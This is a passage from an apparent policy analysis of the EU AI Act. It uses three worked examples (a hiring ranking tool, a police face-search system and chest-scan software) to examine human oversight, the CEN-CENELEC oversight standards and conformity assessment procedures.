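All the figures in this example are illustrative. A large employer uses the ranking tool on 10,000 applicants. The tool rejects 9,000 of them, including 400 whom a careful recruiter would have put forward. Reviewers check either all the rejections or a random 10%, which would contain about 40 of the 400 errors. They correct either 30% or 70% of the errors they see, a range that includes the 39% of silent defects that programmers fixed in the coding experiment.

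The number of wrong rejections left is 400 × (1 − share reviewed × share corrected).

| Rejections reviewed | Errors corrected when seen | Applicants rescued | Wrong rejections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% sample | 30% | 12 | 388 |
| 10% sample | 70% | 28 | 372 |
| All | 30% | 120 | 280 |
| All | 70% | 280 | 120 |

The share of rejections that reviewers see matters most here. If they see a tenth of the rejections and have a 30% correction rate, raising that rate to 70% rescues only 16 more people, while showing them every rejection rescues 108 more. Training reviewers therefore achieves little if an employer shows them only a tenth of the rejections. Once they see every rejection, the same increase in the correction rate rescues another 160 people.

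Reviewing all 9,000 rejections at three minutes each would take 450 hours, though, compared with 45 for the sample. If the employer spread those 45 hours over all the rejections, reviewers would have 18 seconds for each. Their correction rate would surely fall, but a rushed review of all of them would still help more people than a careful sample if it caught more than 7% of the errors (10% × 70%). The employer would have to test whether it did.

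Choosing the sample more carefully may work better. If the tool could flag doubtful rejections well enough that a 10% sample contained half the errors, reviewers who correct 70% of the errors they see would leave 260 wrong rejections instead of 372, in the same 45 hours. This depends on the tool giving low confidence scores to its wrong rejections. A tool that marks down every career break with high confidence would not flag the resulting errors.

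Random samples are more useful for finding a fault than for repairing it. If reviewers find 28 wrong rejections in a sample of 900, they would probably find about 280 if they reviewed all 9,000. That gives the provider good reason to return to the first step and change the model. If a redesign halved the errors to 200, the result would be better than in every row of the table except the last, even without review. Adding full review with a 70% correction rate would leave 60 errors.

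The table leaves out correct rejections that reviewers overturn by mistake. If they overturned 1% of the 8,600 correct rejections, a full review would put forward 86 unsuitable applicants. The employer would lose some time, but that is a much smaller harm than an applicant losing a job because of a faulty score.

Even the best row is not enough to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it doesn't show how errors are distributed between groups. The 120 wrong rejections are 1.2% of all applicants. If 60 of them were among the 1,000 applicants with foreign qualifications, that group would face a 6% chance of a wrong rejection, compared with about 0.7% for everyone else. A gap that large could point to indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin.

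### The deployer's own assessment

Article 9 covers the tool as the provider sells it to every customer. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how their own use of it affects fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, if they use an Annex III system outside critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

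A city council would therefore need an assessment for the ranking tool, but a public hospital would not need one for the chest-scan software, because that software is high-risk under Annex I. The hospital's patients have to rely on the provider's risk management and on medical law.

Before the council first uses the tool, it must describe how it will use it, how often and for how long. It must also describe the groups the tool is likely to affect and the specific risks to them. It must set out how it will implement human oversight in line with the provider's instructions, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

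Article 27 has no equivalent of the requirement that residual risk be "acceptable". The council could write in its assessment that reviewers will see 10% of rejections, acknowledge that hundreds of wrong rejections may remain, and start using the tool anyway. Other laws, such as those on discrimination, might stop it, and the authority would have the council's written acknowledgement. But Article 27 doesn't require the council to send the assessment to the provider, who could learn from it that customers review far fewer rejections than the risk file assumes.

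The 2026 amendment made it easier for deployers to reuse a data protection impact assessment done under the GDPR. Where that assessment already meets a duty in Article 27, the deployer may refer to it or copy in the relevant parts. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, warns that this shortcut could narrow the Article 27 assessment to data protection risks. The amended text gives some protection by allowing a cross-reference only for a duty that the other assessment "already" meets. For example, a document about who can read the CVs and when the council deletes them would not cover the reviewers.

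Article 27 requires only a description of the oversight, so the council might satisfy it by writing "trained staff review the results". A more detailed description could state how many rejections reviewers will see, how long they will have for each, and what share of planted errors they caught in a trial. An authority could then do the calculation above with real numbers.

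## Technical standards for human oversight

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but neither sets a numerical target for engineers. European technical standards should supply some of that detail. CEN and CENELEC released a draft standard on human oversight in 2026, but following it does not yet give providers legal protection.

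### How a standard acquires legal effect

The Commission starts the process by asking the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard. It sent its first request for the AI Act in May 2023, about a year before the Act was final, and an updated one in June 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, the two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline in the first request and the August 2025 deadline in the second.

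CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. Experts whom those organisations appoint write the drafts in a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission described the later steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The national organisations open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment.
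2. The members of CEN and CENELEC vote on the final text, then ratify and publish it as a European standard.
3. The Commission assesses whether the standard fulfils the request and properly covers the legal requirements.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A standard can be bought once it is published, but it has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity. The Journal prints the standard's number and title, not its text. The European Parliament or a member state can object after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

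The European Commission's 2025 request limits the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that a standard, or the relevant part of one, covers. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and this mapping creates the presumption, as Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture*. Articles 9 to 15 bind the provider. An employer that uses the ranking tool gets no presumption that it has assigned competent recruiters or given them enough time, because those duties come from Article 26.

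Standards are voluntary, but a provider that uses its own method gets no presumption of conformity and must show that the method satisfies Article 14. For providers of biometric systems, following cited standards can also determine whether they may assess their own systems.

The Commission often hires consultants to assess standards, but for the AI Act it relies on its own staff. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail and with how they fitted together. The criteria on the officials' checklist include reproducible tests and wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". Requirements should also concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. This last criterion is awkward for human oversight, which depends heavily on who does it and how much time they have. For example, a standard can require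 the provider to test its score display on working recruiters, but it can't require an employer to hire more recruiters.

### One standard cited, the others in draft

CEN and CENELEC adopted their first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. Providers could buy and follow the standard that summer, but they could not rely on the presumption of conformity until the Commission cited the standard. The Commission did so on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Some accounts, including that of the Parliament's research service, call the October citation the standard's publication.

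The research service reported on 21 October that the other standards were still in development. They include CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which carries a warning that it may change without notice. Slovenia's standards body, SIST, released its edition of the cybersecurity draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), in July.

| Standard | Subject | Latest status |
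|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (Article 12) | Draft, sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight (Article 14) | Draft, German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Draft |

EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer body ANEC says the standard also addresses human oversight. But a company can have a good procedure for designing oversight and still sell a tool that recruiters can't oversee. No provider can yet claim a presumption of conformity with Article 14.

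The Commission took 94 days to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the oversight standard takes as long, CEN and CENELEC must adopt it by 30 August 2027 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December, when the oversight duty starts for the ranking tool. Even then, the provider would have almost no time to adapt its design. A careful provider will probably start from the draft and accept that some of the work may be wasted.

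Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if, for example, CEN and CENELEC miss their deadline or their standards do too little to address fundamental rights. The Commission must also have cited no standard for the same requirements and not expect to cite one within a reasonable time. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as the standards, but they are EU legislation, so anyone can read them for free. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

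The missed deadlines probably already meet one of these conditions. But the Commission said in its February reply that it was not planning common specifications and might instead issue guidance to fill the gaps. The ranking tool's provider could learn from guidance what the Commission expects, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity.

International standards don't fill the gap either. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a separate international draft on the subject, ISO/IEC 42105, which providers may find useful. But the Commission has judged ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. Roughly, ISO's management standards deal with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act deals with harm to other people.

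### What the oversight draft covers

CEN and CENELEC first planned a single standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and AESIA's guideline of December 2025 still refers to it. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN sells the full text from €105.20 on its page for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN's free contents list gives only the clause headings, which show the subjects the draft covers but not its requirements. The subjects and requirements may both change after the enquiry.

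The draft connects oversight to risk management. Its headings include identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe" (presumably how long a person has to step in before harm occurs), and selecting and documenting measures. For the ranking tool, one risk scenario might be an update that lowers the scores of everyone with a career break.

Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Software that protects a power grid, for instance, may have to disconnect a line faster than anyone can react. Article 14 has no express exemption for such systems, so the clause should require some other protection, such as fixed limits on what the software may do alone. Letting providers simply record that intervention was infeasible would weaken the Act. A clause on "overload and conflict" could help the recruiter who has 18 seconds per application, especially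 if it required providers to state how many cases one person can review in a day.

The draft also has a clause on conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, and another on "limitations on residual risk". Article 14 does not limit how much risk a provider may leave to an instruction such as "review each score", so a limit in the standard would be new. It could, for example, stop a provider from relying on recruiters to catch hundreds of wrong rejections without having shown that they could.

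The draft goes further on automation bias than the wording of Article 14, because it covers testing as well as awareness. However, the clauses on awareness and testing, which start on page 21, take up less than a page together, leaving little room for a test method, a sample size and a pass mark. Without a required sample size, a provider could report a high catch rate based on only a handful of planted errors.

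The draft treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, and adds a clause on moving to a safe state. The chest-scan software shows why they differ:

- To disregard the output, the radiologist hides the marks and reads the plain scan.
- To override it, the radiologist changes "normal" to "suspicious", and the hospital's records show the new result.
- To reverse it, the hospital undoes something that has already happened, such as the software moving the scan to the back of the queue.
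- In a safe state, the software stops sorting and the scans reach radiologists in order of arrival. It would not be safe if scans stayed stuck in a queue that nobody was reading.

For remote biometric identification, the draft has clauses on technical measures to prevent "unreviewed identification outputs" and on reviewers' independence and competence. Police software might therefore have to withhold a match until two people had confirmed it, and hide each reviewer's verdict from the other. The separate confirmation required by Article 14(5) would then be built into the software and depend less on police discipline. The logging draft has a matching clause on recording who was involved in a review. If the logs also recorded times, an inspector could identify a second reviewer who always agreed within three seconds.

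### How reaction time decides between measures

The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Whether one of them can prevent a particular harm depends on a simple condition:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Suppose the ranking tool rejects applicants automatically and interviews start 14 days later. Recruiters review the rejections once a week, so an error may go unnoticed for seven days. They need another day to decide and two to invite the applicant, so they can correct the error within ten days, before interviews start. If interviews start after five days, a weekly review is too slow. With a daily review, recruiters could correct an error within four days, and the reviews would need no more staff time overall if recruiters read the same number of applications.

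An alert would be faster, but only for errors the tool can detect, such as a CV it could not read properly. Continuous monitoring could show that scores for a whole group had started to fall, but a recruiter would still have to find the people affected.

The police force largely controls how much time it has to review a match from its system. A match from recorded footage harms nobody until an officer acts on it, so the software can hold it until two careful reviews are complete. Checking matches a month after the arrests might reveal a pattern of errors, but it would be too late for anyone wrongly arrested.

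In live identification, by contrast, the software may have to alert somebody at once. Suppose a wanted person will leave a station in two and a half minutes, each reviewer needs a minute, and officers need another minute to reach the person. If two reviewers worked one after the other, the response would take three minutes, which is too long. If they worked at the same time on separate screens, officers would have 30 seconds to spare, and neither reviewer would see the other's answer before giving their own.

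For the chest-scan software, the time available to catch a missed finding depends on the illness. A small tumour usually grows over months, so a radiologist who reads every scan within a few days can catch one the software missed. A collapsed lung can become life-threatening within hours, sometimes minutes. If the hospital lets the software sort the queue and it misses the collapsed lung, that scan may wait all day behind others the software rated more suspicious.

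An alert would not help here, because the software raises none when it finds nothing. Continuous monitoring might show that the share of scans the software marks had dropped from 8% to 1% since the hospital bought a new scanner, but it would not identify the patient in danger. Sometimes the best oversight measure is a rule about the queue. The hospital could require a radiologist to read every emergency scan within an hour, wherever the software has placed it.

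### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 about how CEN and CENELEC develop AI standards. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialised knowledge, much of it in industry. Companies are also the main users of standards, which give them legal certainty. This argument is serious in the case of human oversight because, without a standard, authorities in 27 member states could each interpret "effectively" differently, and a small provider would struggle to satisfy them all.

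Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission disagree about who takes part in writing the standards. The Observatory classified 55% of 143 committee members as representing companies or consultancies and 9% as representing civil society, according to a short summary of its report, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

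Both counts could be accurate. In the first, about 79 of the 143 members were corporate, so reclassifying eight of the consultants as independents would reverse the majority. The official membership list can't show whether most members are corporate, because it gives only the national organisation that appointed each expert. A headcount also wouldn't show who attends every meeting or drafts the text.

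Some public-interest groups do have influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. An association of small businesses convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU also funds some of this work. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions, though these sums cover standards of every kind.

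The Commission rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules require experts to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude people who work for AI providers. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but a weaker reason to keep affiliations secret, since publishing experts' employers would not exclude anyone.

Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice make it harder to treat standards as purely private documents. In one of them, *James Elliott Construction* (Case C-613/14, 2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body writes it, and stressed the Commission's role in monitoring the work and checking the result. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the drafting must also meet rule-of-law principles such as openness. The Commission accepts that it must monitor the process closely, but says it can't interfere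 with technical content that satisfies the law.

*Public.Resource.Org* (Case C-588/21 P, 2024) concerned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations copies of harmonised standards. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned it in 2024 because an "overriding public interest" justified disclosure (Euronews, 2024). Later that year, the European Commission (2024) acknowledged in a decision on medical device standards that people may request harmonised standards under the EU's rules on access to documents.

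The Commission argues that the judgment covers only cited standards, because a draft has no legal effect. It says it must refuse requests for preparatory documents, since disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, considers the question open. She pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026 that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November, she called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

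In the Commission's view, the right of access starts only after the public enquiry ends. A rejected job applicant could request the oversight standard once the Commission had cited it, but could no longer influence what it required. Price is one obstacle to taking part earlier, but few people outside the industry are also likely to know that an enquiry page exists or have the time to study a technical draft. The British enquiry page, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, lets visitors read the draft and comment on it, and shows only four comments.

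Critics also doubt that standards bodies should decide questions about fundamental rights. At a March 2026 hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum opposed outsourcing standards that support EU policies and wanted an accountable body to develop them (EESC, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* is milder. ANEC would keep the present system, provided that standards remain a technical tool and the Commission answers for their compliance with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

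ANEC's distinction works for much of the oversight draft. Stopping software safely and hiding one reviewer's verdict from another are mainly technical questions, but deciding what share of discriminatory scores recruiters may miss is political, because it determines how much unfairness applicants have to accept. If the standard set a pass mark of 70%, a largely private committee would have made that choice. If the standard set no pass mark, each provider would set its own and have a commercial reason to keep it low. Common specifications would at least make the Commission publicly responsible for the figure.

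On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the EU regulation on standardisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications. According to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), an article for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, the proposal also contains new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so CEN and CENELEC will probably finish the oversight standard under the existing rules.

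## When providers may assess themselves

The ranking tool's provider assesses its own product before sale, whether or not any standard exists. The police system's provider may do so only if it has fully applied the relevant standards, so whether the oversight standard arrives in time will affect who checks that system.

Before that, each provider has to judge whether its system is high-risk. This is also a self-assessment, and a provider that wrongly concludes its system is not high-risk will ignore Article 14.

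### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the four kinds of task that can exempt an Annex III system under Article 6(3). In hiring, they might look like this:

- A narrow procedural task: a program finds duplicate applications.
- Improving the result of work that a person has already completed: a program corrects the grammar in a recruiter's interview notes.
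- Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter: a program reports that a department has rejected an unusually large share of applicants over 50.
- Preparing for an assessment: a program translates applications into the recruiter's language.

Because the exemption applies where "any" of these descriptions is fulfilled, a provider could argue that it need not separately show that the system poses no significant risk of harm. Relying on that argument would be risky. For example, a program that condenses each job application to five lines looks like preparation, but if recruiters read only those lines, whatever the program leaves out can't help the applicant.

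The exemption never covers systems that profile people, such as the ranking tool. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. The program that looks for patterns in past decisions could therefore lose the exemption too. It probably profiles nobody if it reports on a whole department, but if it names the recruiter who rejects the most older applicants, it arguably evaluates that recruiter's work. This result is slightly odd, because such a program could help an employer identify which overseers need more training.

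A provider that claims the exemption has to document and register its decision but doesn't need anyone's approval. An authority can correct a wrong classification later. Although the 2026 amendment shortened the register entry, the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) still describe registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

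The Commission may add to or modify the four descriptions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a description if similar evidence shows that deleting it is necessary to maintain protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

Makers of regulated products also have to determine whether their AI is a safety component under the amendment's narrower definition. Under the recitals, the provider determines the system's intended purpose, so the provider's own description strongly affects the answer here too. A product is also not high-risk if the law requires an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

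### Why a human decision does not settle the question

In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission says providers are responsible for classifying their AI systems, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. A provider that is unsure can ask an authority or the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service.

Under the draft, if a company presents its chatbot as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Terms of service that forbid use in hiring would not help if the company's sales examples show a recruiter using the chatbot to rank applicants. The company would then be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to assess the system's compliance.

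According to the law firms' summaries of the draft, a recruiter's final say does not by itself take a hiring tool out of the high-risk category. This makes sense because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. If oversight removed a system from the category, a provider that complied with Article 14 would no longer have to comply with it, and could then remove the controls that had exempted the system.

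The person's role can still be evidence of how much the system influences a decision. A recruiter who sees two applications marked as duplicates can check in seconds whether they are the same, and the mark contains no information about either applicant's merits. A score out of 100, by contrast, suggests an answer to the question the recruiter is supposed to decide. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often rejected the AI's advice, but it still changed the overall pattern of their choices. A provider should therefore be cautious about claiming that its tool has no material influence just because recruiters are free to ignore it.

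### Choosing the procedure

Once a system is high-risk, somebody must establish before sale that it meets the requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out who that is. With the 2026 amendment, a provider can work through it as follows:

1. Does a product law in Section A of Annex I cover the system? If so, the provider follows that law's assessment procedure, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it.
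2. If not, is it a biometric system listed in Annex III? If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise, it must use a notified body.
3. Does it fall under one of the other seven areas of Annex III? If so, the provider uses internal control.

Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and now machinery, are outside this procedure because their own sector's law will govern the assessment.

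The amendment makes clear that when both annexes cover a system, the product law's procedure takes priority. For example, Annex III lists software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, and such software may also be a medical device. If Annex III alone covered the software, it would need only internal control. But if it is also a medical device that an outside body must assess, the provider can't use Annex III to avoid that assessment.

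The three examples come out differently:

| System | Who assesses it before sale | If the provider has not fully applied an oversight standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool | The provider | The provider still assesses it |
| Police face search | The provider, if it has fully applied the standards; otherwise a market surveillance authority | The authority must assess it |
| Chest-scan software | A notified body for medical devices | The notified body assesses it in any case |

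The ranking tool's provider can follow none of the standards and still assess the tool itself before sale, with no outside review required. It would lose the presumption of conformity, which matters if an authority later challenges the tool. An employer could require an independent audit before buying the tool, but that would be a private arrangement, and the provider would still have to complete internal control.

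### Internal control, step by step

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out internal control in three short steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements, including Article 14. It then verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with the documentation.

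The provider assesses human oversight mainly in the second step. Annex IV requires the documentation to include the provider's test reports and an assessment of the oversight measures needed. The ranking tool's file might therefore describe the override button, explain the margin of error beside each score, and report a trial in which recruiters looked for planted errors. If the provider finds that this satisfies Article 14, it signs the declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

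Under Annex VI, the provider examines "the information contained in the technical documentation". The assessment does not have to include a trial with recruiters, so it can only be as good as the documentation. If the documentation contains only a list of buttons and a paragraph on automation bias, the provider has to decide whether that is enough. The duty to test comes from Article 9, and a careful provider would notice at this point that it had no evidence of whether its oversight measures work.

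Annex VI also does not require a different person to do the checking. The engineer who designed the score display could write the section on oversight and then confirm that it complies. Larger companies will probably separate the two jobs, since Article 17 requires them to set out who is responsible for what. That is harder in a company of six people. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", provide the technical documentation in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. A simplified form is reasonable for a small company, but ideally it would still include a full account of how recruiters performed in tests.

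*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) also points out that Annex VI requires only a one-off check of quality management, whereas a notified body keeps returning. The ranking tool's provider must still monitor its product after sale, but no outside assessor returns to check that it does.

### What a notified body examines

Annex VII gives an outside assessor much more to work with. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

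1. The provider applies with its technical documentation and its quality management documents, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.
2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data used to train, validate and test the system.
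4. It may demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
5. It may get access to the model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.
6. It issues a certificate, or refuses one and gives detailed reasons.
7. It carries out periodic audits afterwards and may test the system again.

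The fourth step is the most useful for human oversight. Suppose the provider of a face-search system for stadiums reports that ten reviewers caught 95% of false matches in a test where they had unlimited time and half the pairs were false. The notified body could ask for another test in which false matches are rarer and reviewers work at a normal pace.

At a minute for each pair, a reviewer needs about two hours to get through the 62 errors from the earlier calculation if half the pairs are false matches, but almost 21 hours if only one pair in 20 is false. The short test probably also overstates how well reviewers perform, because false matches are so common in it. A provider that assesses itself has an obvious reason to prefer the short test, but a notified body can refuse to accept it.

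But Annex VII doesn't oblige the notified body to test people. Its detailed provisions on access concern data sets, models and parameters. If a system fails the data requirement, the provider must retrain it before applying again. Annex VII has no such rule for a system whose overseers can't interpret the output. The notified body could still refuse a certificate on that ground, because Article 14 is among the requirements it has to assess. How often it will do so depends on what it regards as an adequate test, which also makes the testing clause in the oversight standard important.

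A notified body can attach conditions to a certificate. For example, if it doubted that one reviewer could work safely at high speed, it might issue the certificate only if the provider's instructions state a maximum number of matches per hour. Deployers would then at least have a figure to follow.

### What neither procedure covers

Both procedures assess the provider before sale. The ranking tool's file may report a trial in which recruiters had three minutes for each application and caught 70% of the tool's errors. An employer that buys the tool may give its recruiters 18 seconds for each application, or show them only a tenth of the rejections. Those recruiters would catch far fewer errors, but the file would still be accurate and the CE mark still valid.

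Neither Annex VI nor Annex VII includes a check on whether the employer trains its recruiters, gives them the authority to depart from the ranking, or rewards them for speed. A notified body has the right to enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, but not the employer's offices or the stadium's control room. The exception is an organisation that builds a system for its own use, such as a police force with its own software engineers, because the designers and the reviewers may work in the same building.

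A notified body can learn about oversight indirectly from the provider's monitoring after sale. Jacobs and colleagues explain that this monitoring is part of the quality management system, so a notified body that audits the system can take the results into account. If reviewers at 20 stadiums had confirmed every match the system suggested for a year, an auditor would have good reason to ask whether they were checking anything. For the ranking tool, only the provider would see such figures, and even the provider might not see them if customers didn't share their logs.

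An assessor can still check whether the provider planned for realistic conditions, as Article 9 requires. If the provider advertises that its tool cuts screening time by 90%, its own assessment shouldn't rely on a trial in which recruiters read everything slowly. A notified body could spot the mismatch by comparing the brochure with the test report, but under internal control the provider has to spot it itself.

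### How a missing standard removes the choice

For biometric systems, self-assessment depends on standards. Article 43(1) requires a notified body in four situations:

- Neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published a standard with a restriction. In this case, the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

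In December 2026, no biometric provider could qualify for internal control, because Article 43(1) concerns the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the only cited standard covers quality management. If this is still true when the rules start on 2 December 2027, every new biometric system in Annex III will need an outside assessment. This includes systems for face search, emotion recognition and categorising people by their biometric data.

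The position is less clear if the Commission cites the standards on risk management, data and accuracy but not the one on oversight. A provider might argue that it has applied every standard that exists. But it probably needs standards for all the requirements before it can use internal control, because otherwise it could assess itself even where no agreed method supports part of the assessment. Jacobs and colleagues read the article this way, and treat incomplete availability of standards like incomplete application of them. On this reading, biometric providers cannot start to assess themselves until the last of these standards is available.

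A provider that applies only part of the oversight standard also loses the option of internal control for the whole system. This would happen, for example, if the standard required software to hide one reviewer's verdict from the other and the provider omitted this because a customer wanted both reviewers to share a screen. Providers therefore have a strong reason to follow the standard in full, even though standards are formally voluntary. The quality of the standard also matters more, because if its testing clause is vague, a provider could satisfy it with a weak test and keep the right to assess itself.

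The Commission could use the rule on restrictions to deal with that problem, by citing the oversight standard but excluding its testing clause. A biometric provider could then assess most of its system alone, while a notified body would examine how well reviewers catch false matches, which is the part of oversight that is hardest to judge from documents.

Providers can normally choose their notified body, but for a biometric system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes on that role. In many countries this is likely to be the data protection authority, which has no commercial reason to please the provider. But the same authority would also supervise the system after sale. If officers in the police example turned out to confirm lookalikes routinely, the authority might have to find fault with its own assessment.

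### Products follow their own sector

The chest-scan software takes the medical devices route. EU law sorts medical devices into classes by risk. The overview by Jacobs and colleagues shows that manufacturers of ordinary devices in classes IIa, IIb and III must involve a notified body, whether or not they follow standards. Software that helps diagnose lung disease should fall into one of these classes. The notified body that assesses its medical safety will also assess whether radiologists can oversee it.

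The 2026 amendment improved this procedure. Under the original Article 43(3), a notified body had to examine the AI system's documentation but not always the provider's quality management, because some product laws don't require that. The Commission's proposal would have added quality management but dropped the provisions on examining and testing the system itself. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, objected that this would only have replaced one gap with another, and argued that both checks were necessary. The final text includes both. The notified body can therefore demand better tests of the chest-scan software with radiologists and later audit what the provider has learned from hospitals.

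Some product laws, such as those on toys, let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. Where the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements. A toymaker whose toy has an AI safety component would need an outside assessment while there was no cited standard for human oversight, even if it had followed every toy standard.

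The amendment confuses this a little by adding that classifying a product as high-risk "does not affect the choice of the conformity assessment procedure". This probably means only that AI does not remove the option of self-assessment for a manufacturer that has applied both the product and the AI standards. A toymaker could read it as permission to keep assessing itself without any AI standards, but that would make the condition about covering all the requirements, which is in the same paragraph, pointless. The recitals also describe manufacturers as relying on standards to comply with both the product law and the AI Act.

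The Act's reliance on product law also leaves a gap. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even those in the higher risk classes. AI in such a device is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), so none of the requirements for high-risk systems apply, including human oversight. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that the legislators didn't intend this, and call it a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction.

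### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This applies whether the provider continues to sell the system or the current deployer keeps using it.

Changes to oversight can meet this definition even if the model stays the same. If the ranking tool's provider unexpectedly replaced the score and its margin of error with a green or red label, recruiters would find it harder to interpret the output, which affects compliance with Article 14. A new model behind the same screen can also make earlier tests of oversight outdated.

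When a system keeps learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determines them in advance and describes them in the technical documentation. The ranking tool's provider could write that the tool will retrain every month on recent applications and that error rates for each group will stay within stated limits. The monthly retraining would then not require 12 assessments a year. Writing that the tool "will improve over time" would be much less reasonable, since nearly any change would fit that description. A sensible plan would also include repeating the test with recruiters at intervals.

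Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or just a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a change is substantial, and it has more work to do if the answer is yes.

A change at the deployer usually doesn't require a new assessment. If an employer halves the time its recruiters have for each application, oversight may become much worse, but the AI system is the same. The employer might breach its own duties under Article 26, yet the provider has no reason to repeat its assessment unless it learns of the change through monitoring. However, a stadium that modified the system itself, by replacing the matching model in its face-search software, would probably become the provider of the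 modified system and have to put it through a new assessment.

### The Commission's role before sale

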